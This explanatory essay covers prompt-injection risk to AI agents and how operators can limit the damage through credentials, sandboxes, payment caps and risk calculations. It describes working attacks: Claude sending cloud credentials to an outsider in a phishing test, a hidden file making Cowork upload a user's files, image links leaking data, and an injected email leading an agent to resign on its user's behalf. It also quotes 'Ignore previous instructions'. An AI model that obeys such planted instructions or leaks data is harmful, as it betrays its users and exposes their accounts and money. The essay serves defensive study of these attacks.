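NVIDIA's article draws on six months of tests by the company's AI red team on agents ranging from simple coding tools to always-on assistants. The testers usually found the same weaknesses in exploitable agents: the agent answered people who should not have had access to it, could run arbitrary code, had unrestricted outbound connections, or could read passwords and keys. NVIDIA does not say how many agents it tested or how often each weakness occurred.

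Missing access control was the most common problem. Some agents held one employee's credentials but answered any authorised user on the internal network, so a colleague could act with that employee's authority. NVIDIA recommends limiting each agent to named users and giving it no more permissions than the person making the request has.

A credential is a password, key or token that proves to another system who is asking. An attacker who steals one can use it from another computer, where the agent's spending cap and monitor do not apply. The red team found credentials in code repositories, command histories and configuration files. Programmers also often keep credentials in environment variables, which are settings a program holds in memory. NVIDIA considers this reasonable when only the company's own code runs there, but an agent that can run commands can print those settings.

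Anthropic tested this danger on its own staff in February 2026. A researcher sent an employee an email that looked like an ordinary request from a colleague, with a prompt to paste into Claude Code. Among routine setup steps, the prompt asked Claude to read a file of cloud credentials and send the contents to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. The instruction came from the user, so a classifier designed to detect departures from the user's wishes had nothing to flag. Anthropic concluded that the only effective defences were to keep the credential file out of the agent's reach and to block the upload.

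Software outside the model can hold the credential and attach it to requests after checking them, so the model never sees it. If an agent needs a credential of its own, NVIDIA recommends a short-lived token that covers only the task, with the operator revoking the token when the task ends. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, similarly keeps the user's main credentials in the computer's password store and gives the agent's workspace a limited token for one session. That token can be revoked without locking out the user.

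If an agent's access token lasts 15 minutes and opens only one supplier's orders, someone who steals it can access those orders until it expires. An attacker can copy a lot of data in 15 minutes, so limiting what the token opens protects confidential data more than limiting how long it lasts. Neither limit stops an attacker from using the token through the agent during the session.

### Outbound connections and sandboxes

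Stolen data has to leave by some route, so NVIDIA recommends blocking all outbound connections by default and allowing only the addresses the task needs. In its tests, these limits forced the red team to do everything through the agent. This was slower and less reliable because the agent sometimes began refusing and the team had to restart the session.

The limits did not stop testers from leading several agents, in small steps, to reveal credentials in the chat itself. Blocking connections therefore protects more against the author of a hostile webpage, who cannot see the agent's replies, than against a person chatting with the agent.

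A sandbox is an enclosed environment in which a program can reach only the files and connections its operator has allowed. Anthropic uses three kinds. In the company's chat product, Claude runs code on Anthropic's servers with a temporary file system for each session. In Claude Code's sandbox, the agent can read files but can write only inside the project folder, and it has no network access by default. Cowork originally ran entirely inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, and still runs code there. That code can access only the folders on the computer that the user has shared.

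An attacker who controls code in Cowork's virtual machine can still ruin files in the shared folder. Cowork therefore offers read-only folders and folders where the agent can write but not delete. The second option may not prevent all losses, since overwriting a file can be as harmful as deleting it unless the system keeps old versions.

Sandboxes can also reduce reviewer fatigue. Claude Code's sandbox cut permission requests by 84 percent because the agent could work inside it without asking.

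But a sandbox protects only what runs inside it. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outsiders reported three flaws that let a downloaded project run code before Claude Code asked the user whether to trust the folder. Anthropic fixed them by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before reading the project's settings. Anthropic advises other developers to be wary of custom components because, in its experience, the parts it had written itself failed while the widely used isolation software held up.

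Isolation also makes monitoring harder for defenders. Companies often run security software that monitors each employee's computer, but it cannot detect what happens inside Cowork's virtual machine. Administrators can retrieve logs afterwards, though Anthropic acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring.

### Delay, detection and recovery

Some actions can't be undone once they take effect, but can be cancelled before then. If the software holds each outgoing payment or email for a day, anyone who spots a mistake in that time can cancel it. The delay is useful only if someone reviews the waiting actions, or if a program compares them with another record, such as the company's purchase orders.

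A backup can undo deletion or alteration, provided that the agent's credentials cannot change it. Otherwise an attacker can destroy both the original and the copy. The backups also have to go back to before the attack began. If a company keeps 30 days of backups and notices after 40 days that someone has been altering its invoices, every copy may contain false figures. Staff should also practise restoring the data to make sure they can.

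David C recommends logging enough to identify suspicious activity, possibly including everything the model reads and writes as well as its tool calls. Attackers usually have to refine an attack, so a run of failed calls may reveal one early. Successful attacks are harder to spot in the logs. Anthropic warns that after hostile text has steered an agent into leaking data, the log may show only an authorised call that worked.

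A planted marker can help show when an agent has read a malicious prompt. After Anthropic's phishing exercise, staff discussed the working prompt in the company's Slack, and somebody noticed that some internal agents read Slack. They added a distinctive string to the conversation so they would know if an agent picked up the text.

The operator also needs a way to stop the agent without relying on the model to follow a stop instruction. The shutdown should cut off the agent's tools, revoke its credentials and cancel actions that are waiting to run. Staff should rehearse the shutdown and time it. If finding the right person and revoking the credentials takes 40 minutes, an attacker making ten £50 payments a minute gets another £20,000.

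Restarting the agent may not end the attack. Many agents keep notes between sessions, and hostile instructions in those notes return every time the agent starts. The operator therefore has to clear the agent's memory or, if the logs show when the attack began, restore a version from before then.

### Hostile instructions on the open web

Attackers are already leaving instructions for agents on public webpages. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* summarises reports by Google and the security company Forcepoint. Google searched an archive that collects 2 to 3 billion pages a month. Some of the hidden instructions it found were harmless advice or pranks, such as asking an AI system to write like a bird. Others were meant to steal keys, delete a user's files or manipulate search results.

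Forcepoint found attempts at fraud. One page contained the full details of a PayPal transaction and instructions for agents that can make payments. Another tried to steer agents to a donation link. A third text appeared on many sites and seemed to be a test, possibly to find out which AI systems would obey before the attacker tried something more harmful.

The number of malicious cases in Google's scans rose by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026. That figure doesn't measure how many agents obeyed. Neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. But Google's scans left out social media, and Forcepoint looked for telltale phrases such as "Ignore previous instructions", so it would have missed attacks worded differently.

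### How far limits protect a purchasing agent

The office-supplies agent could easily come across a page like the one with the PayPal transaction. Suppose it pays from an account holding £200,000, the model obeys every hostile instruction, and the attacker can trigger ten payments a minute. With no limits on payments, a single one can empty the account.

A limit of £50 per payment prevents a single large theft, but an attacker making ten payments a minute can still empty a £200,000 account in 6 hours and 40 minutes, using 4,000 payments. The limit mainly gives the company time to react, so it helps little overnight without an automatic alert.

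A daily limit of £500 caps the loss no matter how quickly the attacker works. If the count resets at midnight, the attacker can take £500 just before and £500 just after, so the software should count the money paid out over the last 24 hours. It should also count all the company's agents together, because 20 agents with separate limits could lose £10,000 a day.

A list of approved payees blocks payments to the attacker's own account. The agent must not be able to edit the list, and a change to a supplier's bank details needs the same protection as a new name. Some entries also permit more than they seem to. If the list includes an online marketplace, the agent may be able to pay any seller there, including the attacker.

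Finally, the software can hold each payment for 24 hours. The table shows the most the company can lose as it adds each limit in turn.

| Limits in force | Noticed after 1 hour | Noticed after 12 hours | Noticed on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | £200,000 | £200,000 | £200,000 |
| £50 per payment | £30,000 | £200,000 | £200,000 |
| Also £500 in any 24 hours | £500 | £500 | £15,000 |
| Also approved payees only | £500, to approved payees | £500, to approved payees | £15,000, to approved payees |
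| Also a 24-hour hold | £0 | £0 | £14,500, to approved payees |

The hold prevents the whole loss if staff notice within a day, but saves only the last day's £500 if nobody notices for a month.

With the approved supplier list in place, an outsider can only waste the company's money on unwanted goods, unless the agent can also change the delivery address and have the goods sent to the attacker. A dishonest supplier on the list can still profit by sending false invoices for £45 each. These look like ordinary purchases and may continue until someone compares the invoices with the deliveries.

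Small losses can also add up across many companies. If 100,000 purchasing agents read a hostile page and 1 percent of them make one £50 payment to a marketplace seller, the attacker receives £50,000. No company loses more than £50, and many will never investigate. The marketplace or payment provider is more likely to notice the pattern because all the payments go to one seller.

These limits can delay or block legitimate purchases. A person would have to approve a £400 printer, and urgent orders would wait a day. An attacker could also use up the daily limit on useless orders, which would stop the agent from buying anything else. The company can reduce these problems by basing the limits on its records of normal spending, perhaps with a shorter hold for suppliers it has used for years.

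The payment limits do not protect information. The attacker could have the agent email one supplier's prices to a competing supplier. The company would lose no money immediately, but its position in later negotiations would be weaker, and it could not undo the leak the way it can replace a leaked password. The company can restrict recipients and hold outgoing emails, but giving the agent only the contract it needs for the current order is the most reliable protection.

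### A breach that spread and two narrower failures

In 2026 attackers took over Instagram accounts using Meta's AI support assistant, which was supposed to help people who were locked out. An attacker could open a chat, name someone else's account and ask for a password reset link at a new email address. The assistant was allowed to send that link, and no other part of the system checked that the address belonged to the account's owner.

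The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) dates the breach to 17 April and Meta's discovery of it to 31 May, 44 days later. Meta reported 20,225 affected people. The Decoder's *Instagram AI chatbot breach may have affected over to 20,000 accounts* notes that Meta calls this figure an upper bound, because some of the logins may have come from the accounts' real owners. Some other news reports call it a minimum.

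The victims included the beauty retailer Sephora and a senior official of the US Space Force, according to Reuters. Attackers also posted pro-Iranian images on the Obama White House account. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that the hackers claimed to have taken short account names with a resale value of more than half a million dollars. Whittaker (2026) explains in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* that an intruder could also read private messages and reach linked accounts.

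People disagree about whether this was an attack on the AI. Experts who spoke to Reuters classed it as prompt injection. Meta maintains in its *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, that the assistant worked as intended, and blames a bug in separate code that should have compared the email addresses. Willison (2026) thinks the case hardly qualifies as prompt injection, since the attackers simply asked, and concludes that nobody should let a support bot hand over an account in one step. Whoever is right, the missing safeguard was a few lines of ordinary code that could have refused every unknown address, whatever the assistant had agreed to.

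One existing control, two-factor authentication, limited the damage. It asks for a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone. If an account's owner had switched it on, attackers could still get the assistant to reset the password, but they could not log in.

Checking the address would shut out honest users who have lost access to their old email account. Meta could have delayed resets for these users, for example by waiting three days and sending a warning to the old address and phone. Attackers could still have requested thousands of resets, but many owners would have had time to object, and their complaints would probably have exposed the flaw well before 44 days had passed.

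On the day the attack was discovered, Meta disabled the assistant and cancelled all the reset links the assistant had sent. It also made the owners of affected accounts prove their identity before logging in again. These steps could return an account to its owner but could not undo the reading of private messages, and Meta did not know what the intruders had read.

A failure in Claude Cowork, reported to Anthropic by an outside party, had much narrower consequences. A file in the user's shared folder contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's own Anthropic account. Claude read other files in the folder and uploaded them to that account. The sandbox allowed the connection because Cowork needs to contact Anthropic's servers to work, and the rule checked only the destination.

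The attacker could take the contents of the shared folder but couldn't reach the rest of the computer or the user's main credentials. That loss could be survivable for someone who had shared one project, but not for someone who had shared a folder of medical records. Software inside the virtual machine now rejects any request to Anthropic's servers that doesn't carry the session's own token. The company also now recognizes that approving an address lets the agent use every function available there, not just contact it.

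Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, another office agent, had a similar gap, which Willison described in May 2026. The agent could email the user without approval, and those emails could contain images from outside addresses. When the user opened one, the request for the image could send the attacker a download link for the user's files. A rule limiting recipients would not have helped, because the emails went only to the user. Microsoft could have prevented this leak by blocking outside images in the agent's emails, and download links that expired within minutes would have given an attacker less time to use them.

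## Deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable

Payment caps, recipient lists and restricted folder access limit the damage from a breach, but someone still has to decide whether to run the agent with the remaining risk. That decision depends on the chance of at least one breach over a stated period, the worst loss one breach could cause, and whether the organisation could recover from it.

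The organisation should first ask whether it could recover from the worst breach. If it could, it can compare the average yearly loss with what the agent earns or saves. If it could not, the average is a poor guide, and the organisation should instead set a maximum acceptable chance of any breach and check whether the evidence shows that the control keeps the chance below that limit.

### One year of attacks

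Suppose that each attempt has a 1 percent chance (*p*) of getting past a control, that every attempt that gets past it is a breach, and that the operator expects 200 independent attempts a year. The chance of at least one breach in a year is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 percent, and the expected number of breaches is 200 × 0.01 = 2.

If each breach costs at most £50, as it might for a purchasing agent with a payment cap, the expected loss is at most £100 a year. Losses would exceed £250 in about 2 years out of 100. An agent that saves a few hours of work a week is easily worth that risk.

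Now suppose the same control protects a customer database, and the first theft would cost £5 million. Stealing the same data again adds little to the loss, so the expected annual loss is £5 million times the chance of at least one breach in a year. That comes to about £4.3 million, which is more than almost any office assistant is worth.

The table repeats both calculations for stronger controls. The last column uses the rule of three to give the number of independent tests the control would have to pass, with no failures, to support each *p* at 95 percent confidence.

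| *p* | Chance of a breach in a year | Expected loss at £50 per breach | Expected loss if the first breach costs £5 million | Failure-free tests needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 87% | £100 | £4.3 million | 300 |
| 0.1 percent | 18% | £10 | £910,000 | 3,000 |
| 0.01 percent | 2% | £1 | £99,000 | 30,000 |
| 0.005 percent | 1% | 50p | £50,000 | 60,000 |

To keep the annual chance of a breach below 1 percent, the operator needs a *p* of about 0.005 percent, and showing that takes about 60,000 tests without a failure. Very few operators could run that many. Even Gray Swan's public contest, with hundreds of participants, produced only about 21,000 attempts per model, and at least some attempts succeeded against every model.

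Reducing the number of attempts or the loss from each breach is usually easier. If the operator can cut the attempts from 200 a year to 20, a *p* of 0.05 percent is enough, and about 6,000 tests without a failure would support it. If no breach can cost more than £50, the company loses at most £10,000 a year, even if all 200 attempts succeed. If it can afford that loss, it can accept the risk without knowing *p*.

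### The case for imperfect controls

A control that a determined attacker would eventually beat can still be worth having, partly because it makes attacks more expensive. Suppose a breach is worth £500 to a criminal and each attempt costs £1. With a *p* of 1 percent, the criminal needs 100 attempts on average and profits by £400. With a *p* of 0.1 percent, the average cost is £1,000, which is more than the breach is worth, so a criminal who cares about money will look for an easier target.

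That argument fails if attempts are nearly free. If each costs a penny, the criminal facing the stronger control spends only £10 on average. Schulhoff, in *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit*, also doubts that the filters now on sale discourage anyone. He runs HackAPrompt, a platform for prompt injection contests, and reports that filters slowed participants in live challenges but did not deter them. But contestants want to win and are not spending money to steal money, so they are probably more persistent than most thieves.

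Imperfect controls also stop careless attacks. Many of the hidden instructions that Google and Forcepoint found on public webpages were crude, and a filter that catches familiar phrases easily removes them. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) explains why such a filter helps less against careful attackers. Early attacks could be as simple as a direct instruction added to a Wikipedia article, but the most effective ones now resemble the deception fraudsters use on people.

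In 2025, outside researchers reported an attack in which an email posed as a follow-up to a meeting about a company restructuring and claimed that the assistant already had authority to process employee records. The attack worked 50 percent of the time in testing, when the user asked the assistant to do research on the day's emails. According to OpenAI, filters that classify incoming text as hostile or harmless do not usually catch attacks this well developed, because recognising them is as hard as recognising a lie.

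A third benefit is that the operator and developer have more time to respond. If an attacker needs hundreds of attempts, the failures may alert the operator before one succeeds, and the developer may find the weakness first. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company tries to find weaknesses before attackers do in Atlas, its web browser with a built-in agent. An automated attacker tries each hostile text on a simulated agent and reads the agent's full reasoning, which OpenAI does not show to outsiders. When the automated attacker finds a new kind of attack, OpenAI retrains the agent against it and looks for gaps in the other safeguards.

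OpenAI's attacker found that an email could tell the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent resigned on the user's behalf instead. Because OpenAI found this attack internally, it had time to train against it before anyone was harmed. OpenAI keeps this advantage only while its attacker finds the attacks that outsiders would find. GPT-5.6 Sol did hardly better than its predecessor on Gray Swan's benchmark, which suggests that OpenAI's attacker may miss many of them.

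The best argument for imperfect controls is that many uses of AI can do little harm. Willison, the best-known critic of 99 percent solutions, conceded in 2022 that 95 percent effective mitigations may be good enough for some applications. Willison also thought filtering might work where an application accepts only a restricted kind of language instead of whole paragraphs of untrusted text.

Schulhoff thinks that 99 percent of company deployments don't need to worry about attacks on the model. His examples are a chatbot with no access to tools or databases, a system that retrieves only documents the user may already see, and an agent that runs code in a sandbox without external data. He gives no data to support the 99 percent figure, and he leaves out some modest harms, such as a poisoned document that makes a support bot quote the wrong price. But his examples are plausible, because a successful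 attacker would gain almost nothing.

Companies already accept a similar risk from their employees. OpenAI compares an agent to a customer service worker who can give refunds. Some customers will lie to the worker, and some lies will succeed, so the company limits the refunds and watches for fraud. The comparison supports caps more than filters. It is weaker in one respect, because employees differ from one another, whereas a text that works on one copy of a model may work on thousands of others the same day.

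Even an inexpensive filter can refuse honest users' requests. Willison pointed out that a translation service that blocks anything resembling prompt injection could not translate his article about prompt injection. An operator should count such refusals before concluding that an extra layer does no harm.

### When the average hides the worst case

Two agents can have the same expected loss and still need opposite decisions. Suppose one company's agent loses £50 twice a year, and another company's agent has a 1 in 50,000 chance each year of losing £5 million. Both losses average £100 a year. The first company will hardly notice its losses. If the second company has £2 million in reserves and no insurance, the loss would put it out of business, and it could never earn the money back.

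Nobody could confirm the 1 in 50,000 figure either. With 200 attempts a year, it requires a *p* of 1 in 10 million, and supporting that value would take about 30 million tests without a failure. The expected loss looks small only because the operator multiplied a very large loss by a probability that nobody can measure.

Mistakes in *p* also matter more when the loss is large. Suppose an operator believes *p* is 0.005 percent and the true value is ten times higher, which is a modest error given how far adaptive attacks have moved published results. The annual chance of the £5 million loss is then 9.5 percent instead of 1 percent. By contrast, if a control rated at 1 percent fails 10 percent of the time but each breach costs only £50, the expected loss rises from £100 to £1,000, and the company can discover this mistake from its accounts and correct it. Even when *p* is right, a 1 percent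 annual chance of the large loss becomes 9.6 percent over ten years.

Some losses can't sensibly be priced in money. If an agent leaks medical records, the hospital can estimate its fines and legal fees, but the patients, who never agreed to that calculation, lose their privacy. An attacker may also do irreversible harm without expecting to profit, so making an attack more expensive deters someone with a grudge less than it deters a thief.

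The worst loss is easy to underestimate. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies describe an imaginary purchasing agent with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. Other agents rely on its output. An attacker who compromises one minor tool in its workflow can then change contracts and approve payments, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action. An operator who considered only the minor tool would have rated the risk as low.

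The same guidance gives an example in which a breach destroys the evidence needed for recovery. A dishonest employee asks an agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent has permission to do both. Once the logs are gone, the company may never learn what else happened. The agencies recommend requiring a person to approve any request to delete logs, and isolating agents so they cannot write to the logs.

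They also recommend human approval for system resets, outgoing network traffic and the deletion of critical records, and say the system's designers should decide when the agent must ask. Human reviewers can miss dangerous actions, as Anthropic's experiment with paid testers showed, so approval is a weak safeguard for actions that can't be undone. It is safer to remove the agent's ability to take those actions or to block them with a fixed rule.

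It can be hard to tell which actions are harmless. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has published a framework for rating the actions of agents that defend computer networks, according to ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*. Organisations can use it to automate the least risky actions first, which are often those where the agent only advises a person. The NCSC's Dave Chismon warned that researchers still need ways to prove that actions rated as low risk really are.

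### What laboratories and public bodies have said

None of the main organisations claims that a complete fix for prompt injection is close, though some are firmer about this than others. In May 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that no model is completely immune and that its goal was to make attacks "much harder, costlier, and more complex". In December 2025, OpenAI called prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", much like scams aimed at people. That same month, David C of the NCSC wrote that it may never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection. Schneier on Security went furthest, saying in July 2026 that prevention is impossible in the general case, though developers are getting much better at blocking specific cases.

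An operator does not have to settle which of these is right, because a system that goes live this year will have some failure rate whatever researchers achieve later. Deciding how high a rate to tolerate is harder, and opinions vary. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that safeguards had cut the success rate of attacks on its browser agent from 23.6 to 11.2 percent when the agent acted without supervision. Willison (2025) called 11.2 percent "a catastrophic failure rate". Anthropic did not recommend running the agent unsupervised, and by default the agent asked before risky actions such as making a purchase.

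By November Anthropic had reduced the success rate of individual attacks against Claude Opus 4.5 to 1.4 percent. Anthropic wrote that even a 1 percent success rate "still represents meaningful risk", but cited the improvement as a reason for offering the browser agent to all subscribers on its Max plan. It judged the risk real but acceptable for those customers, though the announcement gives no estimate of how much a breach would harm them.

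Many companies were more cautious at the time. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reported that 98 percent of business leaders were unwilling to let AI agents act in their core systems.

Anthropic's later results are much better. In July 2026 it reported that no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios with its strongest safeguards on. The Decoder suggested that the model might have solved the problem for browsers, but 129 scenarios are far fewer than the 60,000 tests in the annual example. The results could justify letting the agent compare prices, but not giving it access to a database whose theft would cost £5 million.

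Neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind relies on a resistant model alone. OpenAI wrote in March 2026 that designers should constrain the impact of manipulation "even if some attacks succeed". Its Safe Url safeguard is designed to detect when the assistant is about to send information from a conversation to an outside party. The software then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transmission. Google DeepMind had recommended several layers of protection in May 2025, of which hardening the model was only one.

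The main difference between the NCSC and the laboratories is that the NCSC is readier to tell organisations not to use the technology. In December 2025, David C suggested that a language model may be the wrong choice where the remaining risk is too high for the system. He also warned buyers about products that claim to stop prompt injection, and preferred suppliers who understand how their product reduces it. In May 2026, the NCSC joined the Australian Signals Directorate and others in advising organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks.

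The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) hardened its tone in August 2026, after several AI models took unauthorised actions. Ollie Whitehouse, its chief technology officer, said that relying on detection alone after an incident "will not be enough". Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the centre's interim advice, published on 20 August, was that organisations should not depend only on a model's built-in safeguards and should regularly reassess whether an agent's autonomy is still in proportion to the risk they are willing to take.

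These organisations have different incentives. The laboratories sell agents and gain when customers accept more risk. The NCSC does not miss out when a company avoids using agents, so it has less reason to consider what the company gives up by being cautious. A company that wants to automate its invoices should listen to both but make its own estimate of the loss.

### An acceptance checklist

Before switching an agent on, the operator should be able to confirm each of these points:

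- A named person owns the risk and has the authority to stop the agent.
- The operator knows the worst loss from each action, including losses through other systems that rely on the agent.
- No single breach can cause a loss that the organisation, or the people whose data it holds, could not recover from. Where an action could do so, code outside the model blocks it.
- The estimated number of attempts includes those from replacement accounts. The estimated failure rate allows for private rehearsal and for attacks copied from elsewhere.
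- The failure rate comes from adaptive attacks on the whole system, in the setting where people will use it. The calculation uses the upper bound on that rate.
- The expected yearly loss at that upper bound is smaller than the agent's benefit, after subtracting the honest work that the controls block.
- Staff have rehearsed the shutdown and the recovery, and both are fast enough to keep the loss within the estimate.

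An email assistant protected only by a 99 percent filter fails on the third point, because one malicious email that gets through can leak a passport number, and the leak can't be undone. If ordinary code lets the assistant send messages only to recipients the user has chosen, and blocks the other ways data could leave, the remaining danger is mostly false or misleading text. Many users could accept that in a summary of newsletters, though perhaps not in instructions to a bank.

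The same model can resist attacks in one setting and fail in another. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment without additional safeguards, but attackers eventually breached more than half of the computer-use scenarios even with safeguards on. A company that read only the coding result could approve a computer-use product without knowing how vulnerable it was.

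### Findings that should reopen the decision

A single breach can show that the original estimate was wrong. If the operator believed that *p* was 0.005 percent, the chance of any breach among 200 attempts was only 1 percent, so the first one is strong evidence of a higher rate. If the operator accepted a *p* of 1 percent and losses of £50, two breaches a year are normal, but the chance of six or more is less than 2 percent.

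The operator should also recalculate the remaining risk if logs show more attempts than expected, if testers find a new way past the controls, or if an attack works on a similar product. A new tool or data source changes the worst loss even when the failure rate stays the same. So does a failed recovery exercise, because the operator had assumed the repair would work.

Changing the model is another reason to reassess the risk, even when the new model comes from the same developer. In the Gray Swan benchmark that Schneier on Security quotes, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 20.0 percent of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, 30.4 percent against GPT-5.6 Terra and 43.9 percent against GPT-5.6 Luna. A company that moved from Sol to Luna would more than double that risk without changing its own software.

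A newer model may not have a lower measured attack success rate. Opus 4.6 withstood every attack in its coding test, but a few months later VentureBeat reported that single attempts against Opus 4.8 in a coding environment succeeded 7.03 percent of the time, and 2.09 percent with safeguards. The later test may have used a stronger attacker, so it does not show that the newer model is weaker. An operator who had relied on the earlier zero would still have had to reconsider, because real attackers can improve too.

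A company that reopens the decision can restrict the agent instead of switching it off. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends giving agents access and autonomy in stages, and taking some away when they fail. After an unexpected breach, the company with the purchasing agent could let it keep preparing orders but have a person make the payments until new tests support letting the agent make them again.
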